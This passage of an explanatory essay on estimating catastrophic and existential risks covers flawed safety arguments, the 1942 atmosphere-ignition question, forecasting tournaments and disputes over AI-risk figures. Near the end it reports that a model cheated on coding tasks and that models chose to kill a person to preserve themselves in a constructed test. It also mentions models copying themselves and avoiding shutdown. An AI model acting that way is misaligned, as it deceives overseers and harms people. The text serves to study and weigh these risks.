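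A scenario can also be irrelevant to a decision without an opposite scenario to cancel it, if the decision barely changes how likely it is. Some astronomers fear that sending messages into space could attract hostile aliens. AI Impacts notes the reply that aliens could probably detect our radio signals anyway. If so, sending messages adds little to the danger, and even a large danger is little reason not to send them.

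### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

Some entries on a list come with a calculation showing that the danger is extremely small. Ord and his co-authors point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability we actually want is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't.

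Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Then:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

The result is about a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Putting the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong for about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. One argument for the safety of the Brookhaven collider had around 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

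The hardest number to supply is the risk if the argument fails. In this example it makes the following difference:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, but admit that for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva we have very little idea what the number should be. It should reflect whatever we would have believed without the proof of safety, because a flaw in the proof isn't evidence of danger. The paper describes a case in which researchers found a gap in the safety argument for the Brookhaven collider, which had been running for five years by then. When the researchers repaired the argument, their new upper limit on the risk was lower than the old one.

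Under the formula, some very small probabilities are still hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Geneva collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That may be a fair estimate if the physics is right, but nobody can be sure enough of the physics to treat it as the overall risk.

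A conclusion is much more reliable when several independent arguments support it. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, provided they don't share an assumption. A later safety study of the Geneva collider used three arguments in sequence. The first was that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. The last was that if black holes didn't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

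Doubt about an alarming argument lowers the estimate of the risk. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if the argument is sound and a 2% chance if it is not. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound should put the overall risk at 46%. A reader who gives it a 10% chance should put the risk at about 11%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% or more, as Yampolskiy does, needs to be almost certain that the reasoning contains no mistake.

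Many warnings are also conditional, and people often quote them without the condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that people will build it that way, and an 80% chance that Christiano is right if they do, the probability of losing control by this route is 40%.

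### The atmosphere in 1942 and the bar for acceptable risk

The best historical test of this argument comes from the development of the atomic bomb. Ord (2022) describes a meeting of American scientists in the summer of 1942, led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller. Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. He thought the heat might start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water that would spread around the planet.

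Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, and the scientists immediately did further calculations. These convinced them, including Teller, that a runaway reaction was impossible and had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, firmly rejected this account. When Kent asked him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen the detailed calculations.

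Bethe was probably right about the physics, but "impossible" only means that P(X|A) is zero. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield five megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form, and the bomb released three times the predicted energy. Ord points out that these scientists knew more about fusion than their predecessors and had spent much longer on that calculation than their predecessors had spent on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He concludes that the chance of a major error in 1942 was uncomfortably high. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the work, and the people doing it wanted the bomb badly.

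Several scientists have since said how large a risk to humanity they would accept. AI Impacts collected their figures, which are very far apart:

| Who and for what | Acceptable chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, the atomic bomb | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, ten years of the Brookhaven collider | 2 in 100 million | 160 |
| Kent, one year of a physics experiment | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 |
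| The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, powerful AI | perhaps 2 in 100 | 160 million |

Part of the gap comes from what each person expected in return for the risk. Compton feared a Nazi bomb, and Aaronson imagined an AI that answered all of humanity's greatest questions. A collider offers much less, so it makes sense to accept less risk for it.

Dar and his colleagues calculated an upper limit on the risk, called it "safe", and added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong, because a risk of 2 in 100 million every ten years, repeated 50 million times, would make disaster more likely than not. He also worked out that their limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths in the population of the time, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public.

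Kent based his much stricter limit on the rules for radiation hazards. The reasoning is consistent, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it. If the argument for an experiment's safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below 1 in a trillion. Nobody could show that for an experiment with a known route to disaster. Kent's limit is more useful as a warning against calling small risks "safe" than as a rule for laboratories.

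Price's general principle, which he calls "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. The principle is why he and Connelly demanded such good grounds from anyone who dismisses a possible catastrophe.

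The principle seems right, but it only identifies which dangers are worth examining. Many scenarios would meet Price's standard, and meeting it doesn't give any of them priority over the others.

Whether we can ignore a low probability also depends on what we would do about it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If an impact killed all eight billion people, that would mean eight expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use, removing the danger would be worth about $80 million a year. That could justify some telescopes but not a fleet of spacecraft on permanent standby.

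According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark has asked AI companies to follow the example Compton is supposed to have set and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. It would be useful for companies to state a figure and their reasons for it. But AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating one, so any figure would be a guess. Physicists in 1942 had well-tested theories to calculate with, but if Bethe was right, the original Compton constant was also a guess.

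### What a list is good for

A list of catastrophes is useful for finding measures that help in many scenarios. Large asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all fill the upper atmosphere with dust, ash or soot and ruin harvests around the world. Pinker mentions growing food under artificial light or making it in factories as ways to survive such disasters. Either could help in all three, so food planners wouldn't need to know which one was coming.

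Such a measure could beat a more specialized one. Suppose three scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century. A specialized measure that halves one of the risks lowers the total risk by 5 in 10,000, while an emergency food system that cuts each risk by a quarter lowers it by 7.5 in 10,000. A measure's value depends on how much probability it removes, so helping in fifty scenarios that will almost certainly never happen is worth very little.

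Some of these benefits were unexpected. The *New York Times* article that Torres quotes says that American financial markets reopened quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly because of lessons from the work on Y2K. A fair account of the value of the $100 billion would include this benefit, though it doesn't show that the money was well spent.

Better ways of checking dangerous research also help with more than one danger. Ord suggests that the bomb project could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping and a separate group to analyse the problem from scratch. Kent wants authorities to agree on how much risk is acceptable long before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in the experiment. Either idea could work for a new pathogen or a new AI system as well as for a collider.

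The other use of a list is to decide what to investigate. *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price, 2024) describes the early thinking at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its founders expected many of the possibilities to turn out negligible, but wanted to consider a wide range at first because missing a real one would do so much harm. Price applies the same idea to unlikely benefits, such as cold fusion, which most physicists dismissed soon after two chemists announced it in 1989. Google later paid several laboratories to re-examine it, and their results were mainly negative. Funding the work still seems reasonable, since it cost very little compared with what a cheap new source of energy would be worth.

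Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, when they feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create deadly germs. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked for a pause in some experiments. The next year, participants at a conference agreed that most of the work could resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities relaxed as evidence of safety built up. Berg later said that the scientists had overestimated the risk, but that caution was sensible because they had no data.

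The best entries to investigate are often those where a little work could change the estimate a lot. Suppose one danger has a well-established probability of 1 in 10,000, while another's could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, and three months of calculation would probably show where in that range it falls. The ministry should usually pay for the calculation, even if its current best guess for the second danger is lower. Spending the whole budget on the most alarming guess would be a mistake, partly because the highest of many rough estimates is usually too high. The ministry should also keep some money for dangers that aren't on the list yet.

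## How probabilities are estimated for well-studied and for speculative risks

A probability of 1 in 1,000 can come from counting craters or from brief reflection, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rates the methods behind them. In these ratings, "rigour" means how well a method uses the limited evidence available.

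| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for decisions | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Adapting tested models | High | High | High | Very low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Averaging many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
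| Argument alone | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |

Past events got low marks because the ratings are for catastrophes such as the collapse of civilization or human extinction, and there are no past human extinctions to count. For common events such as house fires, last year's count is an excellent guide to next year's. A reply to the survey, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, agrees that past events can't give us a probability for the most severe cases. The best-rated method is also the hardest to use, which probably helps explain why weak estimates are so common.

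### Counting past events

Asteroid impact has the best-supported estimate, because craters record past impacts and astronomers can count the objects still in orbit. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives a chance of about 1 in 10 million a year for an impact large enough to cause extinction, based on work published in 2004. Over a century that is about 1 in 100,000, or ten times Ord's figure. One likely reason for the gap is that astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, and they know of none that will hit it this century.

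Most hazards have a much shorter record. Suppose a disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, and we have 100 years of data. The chance that the data contain no disaster at all is:

0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

Someone who relied on the count would therefore probably conclude that the disaster never happens. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo, who gives this example, recommends counting near misses as well. But somebody has to decide what qualifies as a near miss. Rowe and Beard ask whether it matters if a plane misses a building by one metre or two.

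A regular pattern can mislead too. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart, so seismologists expected the next one in 1988, but it came in 2004.

Estimates of extinction risk face a further problem, which researchers call the *anthropic shadow*. Only survivors can look back, as in Torres's point about failed prophecies, so the fact that humanity has not gone extinct is somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

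Researchers can also extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. Suppose an outbreak of some disease kills at least 1,000 people once a decade, and outbreaks ten times as deadly are a third as common. An outbreak that kills at least 10 million people would then happen about once every 810 years. If outbreaks ten times as deadly are only a tenth as common, it would happen once every 100,000 years. A few decades of data on small outbreaks might fit either assumption fairly well.

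A third approach is to multiply the chances of steps that have each happened before. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby did this for experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily. In their model, a pandemic requires a laboratory worker to catch the virus and safety measures to fail afterwards. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done such experiments, used the same model and got an estimate more than ten million times lower. He objected that the older data on laboratory infections didn't reflect modern safety standards. That is a fair point, but the gap shows how much the result of a simple formula depends on the numbers a person chooses to put into it.

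### Models and fault trees

Researchers can apply a tested model to conditions that nobody has recorded. Climate scientists check their models against past temperatures and then run them for a much warmer world. A key result is *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Rowe and Beard cite a judgement by the UN's climate science panel that a sensitivity above 6°C was "very unlikely", which the panel defines as a probability of 0–10%. They also point out that a century of research had not lowered the upper end of the estimates. In 2021 the panel narrowed its "very likely" range to 2–5°C.

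That range is not yet a probability of extinction, because somebody still has to judge how the warming would affect harvests, states and wars. Beard and colleagues also warn that most such models were not designed for catastrophes. When one produces an extreme result, scientists may disagree about whether it reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

Engineers use *fault trees* to work backwards from a failure to the events that could cause it. If two events must both happen, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If either is enough, they add the probabilities and subtract any overlap. Anthony Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and got a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year.

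The top of that range looks too high. At 7% a year, the two countries would have had only about an 8% chance of avoiding such a war in the 35 years since the Soviet Union broke up. But even 0.1% a year would be alarming. Rowe and Beard worry that such a wide range will lead officials to decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, even though the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

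Fault trees are also poor at handling events that tend to happen together. Suppose an accidental launch requires a serious false alarm, which has a 10% chance of happening each year, and officers who fail to recognize it, which has a 1% chance. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that one year in ten is a crisis, when the two chances are 55% and 5.5%, and that in calm years they are 5% and 0.5%. The averages are still 10% and 1%, but the chance of a launch is:

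(0.1 × 0.55 × 0.055) + (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.005) ≈ 0.33%

That is about 1 in 300. A *Bayesian network* deals with this by including how each event changes the chances of the others. Beard and colleagues rate these networks above fault trees for rigour and handling uncertainty, but the modeller has to supply the extra probabilities.

Barrett and Seth Baum have drawn a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, with six conditions that must all be met. The tree is useful for finding places to intervene, but it doesn't make the risk well studied, because the probabilities of the six conditions have to be estimated by other means.

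### Expert judgement and argument alone

Estimates of the risk from AI have usually been based on opinion. In the survey by Beard and colleagues, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. Some of the best-known figures for other risks were never meant as forecasts. Martin Hellman gave a low estimate for nuclear war so that readers wouldn't dismiss him as alarmist. The economist Nicholas Stern published a figure for human extinction to show the highest rate at which he thought anyone could justify discounting the welfare of future people. Others have since quoted Stern's figure as an estimate of the danger.

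Averaging many opinions helps if people judge independently, because their errors tend to cancel out. But experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may share their errors. Averages can also contradict one another. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 50% and 10% respectively. Multiplying the medians, 50% and 10%, gives 5%. But the experts' overall estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 1%, with a median of 1%.

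More structured methods try to improve the judgements before combining them. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. It has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but experts can't be tested on past human extinctions because there have been none.

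The weakest estimates come from argument alone. The best known is the *doomsday argument*, which the physicist Richard Gott applied to the age of our species. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If we are equally likely to be living at any point in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of it. In that case, the time remaining is at most 1/39 of the time that has passed:

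200,000 / 39 ≈ 5,100 years

This gives a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years, and another version of the argument gives a 20% chance within a century. Gott's calculation includes nothing about weapons, viruses or computers, so it would have given almost the same answer in 1940 as in 1960. Beard and colleagues think such arguments may still help people choose a prior. That is a modest use, though priors have a lot of influence when there is little evidence to update them.

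### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most ambitious attempt at structured judgement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. Roughly half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. Some of the organizers had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasters in this field wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and that good early indicators are hard to find.

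Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organizers merged the teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the others had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they won cash prizes for explanations that their teammates found useful.

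These were the median final forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

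A catastrophe here meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects.

The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar hazards, where they could consult a long record, but differed by a factor of about eight on AI. General pessimism alone therefore does not explain the experts' higher estimates for AI. People who had studied all these dangers also ranked them differently. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics far above that from nuclear war.

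In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute reported that few participants changed their minds after months of debate, despite the prizes for persuasion. Forecasts changed most clearly on extinction by AI, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, partly because news about AI may have caused it. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

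*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions where a wrong forecast wouldn't embarrass them for decades. If they had weighed each piece of evidence carefully, their forecasts should have moved closer together. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

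The institute then tried a longer discussion with just 22 people. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Some participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end the two groups seemed to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly changed. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. On average, they expected the best one to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

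The two groups were much closer about the longer term. Asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about *when* AI becomes dangerous. Someone who responds to a warning about AI by calling the danger remote may agree with the person giving the warning more than either realizes.

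The least reassuring result came from members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the two groups in the tournament. The researchers then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without a particular number in mind.

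Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. Nobody had tested this at the time of Karger's interview. He recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

The participants weren't a random sample either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three other superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real.

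### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025 the organizers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
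|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, but that doesn't mean they were right about extinction. They also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, but it didn't happen. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

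Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, which supports using groups rather than famous individuals. But the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate, so we can't yet use short-term results to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

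Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which plans to question AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would develop. The institute later corrected that report because it had misdescribed a question that asked respondents to predict other people's answers. In 2026 the institute repeated its question about AI's effects by 2040, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes.

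The panel's figures for catastrophe come from a survey in May and June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes. It used the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament, but asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI develops by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

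| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reader who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The figures for slow and rapid progress are close to the 2% and 12% that superforecasters and experts gave for AI in 2022. This could be a coincidence, since different people answered. It might also mean that part of the old disagreement was about how fast AI would progress, although worried and unworried participants in the tournament made similar short-term forecasts.

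The panel's estimates of how AI compares with other dangers also depend on the pace of progress. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. So the claim that the real danger lies elsewhere could be right if progress is slow and wrong if it is rapid.

### Why worry settles on risks that are hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that people who study existential risk often worry most about the dangers they understand least. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he explains how this could happen even if everyone reasons well.

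Suppose you hear about several possible threats to humanity and give each a 10% chance of being a major risk. A full investigation of any one of them would then have about a 90% chance of leaving you less worried. You can investigate some of them properly, and most of those will turn out to be minor. Garfinkel's example is overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought might soon destroy civilization. But when you can't get a clear answer about a threat, your estimate stays near 10%, so after some years the unclear threats are at the top of your list.

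He illustrates this with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and you think each has a 10% chance of being the paying kind. You can pull the levers but can't see the payouts. The first machine has a model number, so you can call the manufacturer and ask which kind it is. The second has no markings.

| What the manufacturer says | Chance | First machine | Second machine |
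|---|---|---|---|
| It never pays | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| It always pays | 10% | 100% | 10% |

On average, the phone call doesn't change your estimate for the first machine, since 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% is still 10%. But nine times out of ten, you will rightly end up preferring the machine you know nothing about. Garfinkel draws the same conclusion about AI. It can be rational to worry more about the unclear risk, and to work on it, because you can't rule out the worst case, even if you expect better-informed people to later think you worried too much.

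One reader objected that if any machine with a model number paid, you would find it and stop thinking about the unmarked one. The likelihood of finding one depends on how many machines you can check. If each has a 10% chance of paying, the chance that none pays is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, with five machines and about 12% with 20. Garfinkel answered that very few dangers deserve a first guess as high as 10%. He tentatively listed six, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

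Another reader thought that 10% was too high for most candidates. Many things might make someone think "maybe that could be a huge threat", and this reader expected about 99% of them to come to very little. Suppose you would lower your estimate to 1% in those cases, and raise it to 100% in the rest. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you expect to reach later:

(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1.00) ≈ 2%

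This is a useful check on anyone's first reaction, but the answer depends heavily on how often scares turn out to be real. If one in ten did, the same calculation would give about 11%. Garfinkel was considering only the most plausible candidates, and he agreed that a first guess below 1% would be reasonable for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.

Priors matter most for the risks we can't analyse. Suppose two people accept the same argument for AI risk, and both think it is three times as likely to look convincing if the danger is real as if it isn't. The argument would move someone who began at 50% to 75%, and someone who began at 1% to about 3%. Garfinkel suspects that differences in priors explain much of the spread in estimates. Some people ask what evidence there is that AI *won't* kill everyone, which makes sense only if they began with a high probability.

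The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays, that some high estimates of existential risk have not held up under close examination. Climate change is one of his main examples. He objects that concern has drifted towards engineered pandemics and AI, where outsiders find the claims much harder to check. If a field's risk estimates often fall under scrutiny, that is a good reason to start with a lower estimate for the next risk it proposes.

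Garfinkel and Thorstad describe much the same pattern, and either of their explanations fits it. The slot machine example shows that people's worry could concentrate on unclear risks without anyone exaggerating. But the example depends on the first guess being fair, which Thorstad doubts. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, say that the field has not yet worked out how to compare risks backed by different amounts of evidence.

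### Whether anyone should act on such numbers

Some critics think governments should ignore these estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). In their view, there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the chance of extinction by AI, and no tested theory from which to calculate it. They argue that forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and that nobody can show that any forecaster is good at judging events this rare.

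Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. If 1% was right for each, the chance of this result was 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the true chance of each was one in a million, the result was almost certain. So even a hundred forecasts would barely help us tell a sound estimate from one that was 10,000 times too high.

The usual reply is that people can't avoid estimating, because any decision about a danger implies something about its probability. Karger says that officials who debate these risks are already relying on forecasts and rarely state them. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a disaster killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so the measure is worth buying if:

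(probability ÷ 2) × $10 trillion > $1 billion

That is true for any probability above 1 in 5,000. The government acts as though the probability is lower when it refuses, even if nobody has named a figure. It may have other reasons for refusing, such as doubting that the measure would work.

This reply is correct, but it justifies less than people sometimes suppose. To decide whether to buy the measure, the government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 1 in 5,000. It would buy the measure at either 3% or 0.38%, so it wouldn't have to decide between the experts and the superforecasters. It wouldn't buy the measure at 1 in 30 million, and then the reliability of the estimate would matter a great deal.

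Karger recommends testing a decision this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and reaches very different results depending on which group's figures it uses. Karger thinks such a difference should make us less confident in the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a fairly similar view. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but they would reject costly restrictions on AI that only a high estimate could justify.

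Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the arguments behind the numbers. They have an obvious stake in the dispute, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that current training methods will give powerful AI strange goals and that the AI will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues complain that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AI we have now, because a chatbot's bad behavior would be taken to confirm it and good behavior could be explained as pretending.

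They compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it would be absurd to think so without specific evidence. They also point out that engineers made cars and planes safer by watching them fail and fixing the faults, and they expect the same to work for AI.

The complaint about testing is a good one, because a theory that fits every observation isn't supported by any of them. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. As one commenter replied, some failures may appear only in very capable systems, and an argument about those failures can be sound before anyone has built such systems. Another pointed out that an AI wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous, since a person with ordinary selfish goals might be dangerous enough if they became superintelligent.

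Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they count this as evidence against the theory. By the same reasoning, serious misbehaviour should raise the estimated probability of the danger.

### When a speculative risk becomes measurable

Asteroid impact was once a speculative risk too. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust, in rock from when the dinosaurs died out. Astronomers later counted asteroids in telescope surveys, which replaced much of the argument about the risk. The measured risk turned out to be low, as Garfinkel would expect for most candidate risks.

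The argument that AI could cause extinction depends on five claims: that people build systems more capable than themselves, that those systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, that they act against people to achieve those goals, that people fail to stop them, and that the result kills everyone. The forecasts that can now be checked concern the first claim, and AI has progressed towards that point faster than either group expected.

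Misconduct by existing AI systems provides some evidence on the second and third. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and that several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. Barnett and colleagues, who quote these examples, answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. Because the scenario was artificial, the result shows that models can choose to kill but not how often they would do so outside a test.

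None of this measures whether people could stop a much more capable system, or whether the harm would reach everyone. The 22 people in the institute's long discussion did identify evidence that would bear on the first question. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, a forecast that events could prove wrong.

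Estimates of AI risk may eventually draw on records of actual harm. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such events happen, researchers will be able to count them, as they count outbreaks of disease. But to estimate the chance of human extinction from those counts, they would still have to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger.

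## Why the risk at the top of a ranking is probably overestimated

When a ministry ranks dangers by estimated risk and starts with the highest, that top estimate is probably too high. Every estimate contains some error, and a danger is more likely to reach the top if its error is an exaggeration. This is true even if the people who made the estimates had no general tendency to exaggerate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about managers choosing between projects, but the mathematics is the same for dangers.

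### How ranking turns fair estimates into high ones

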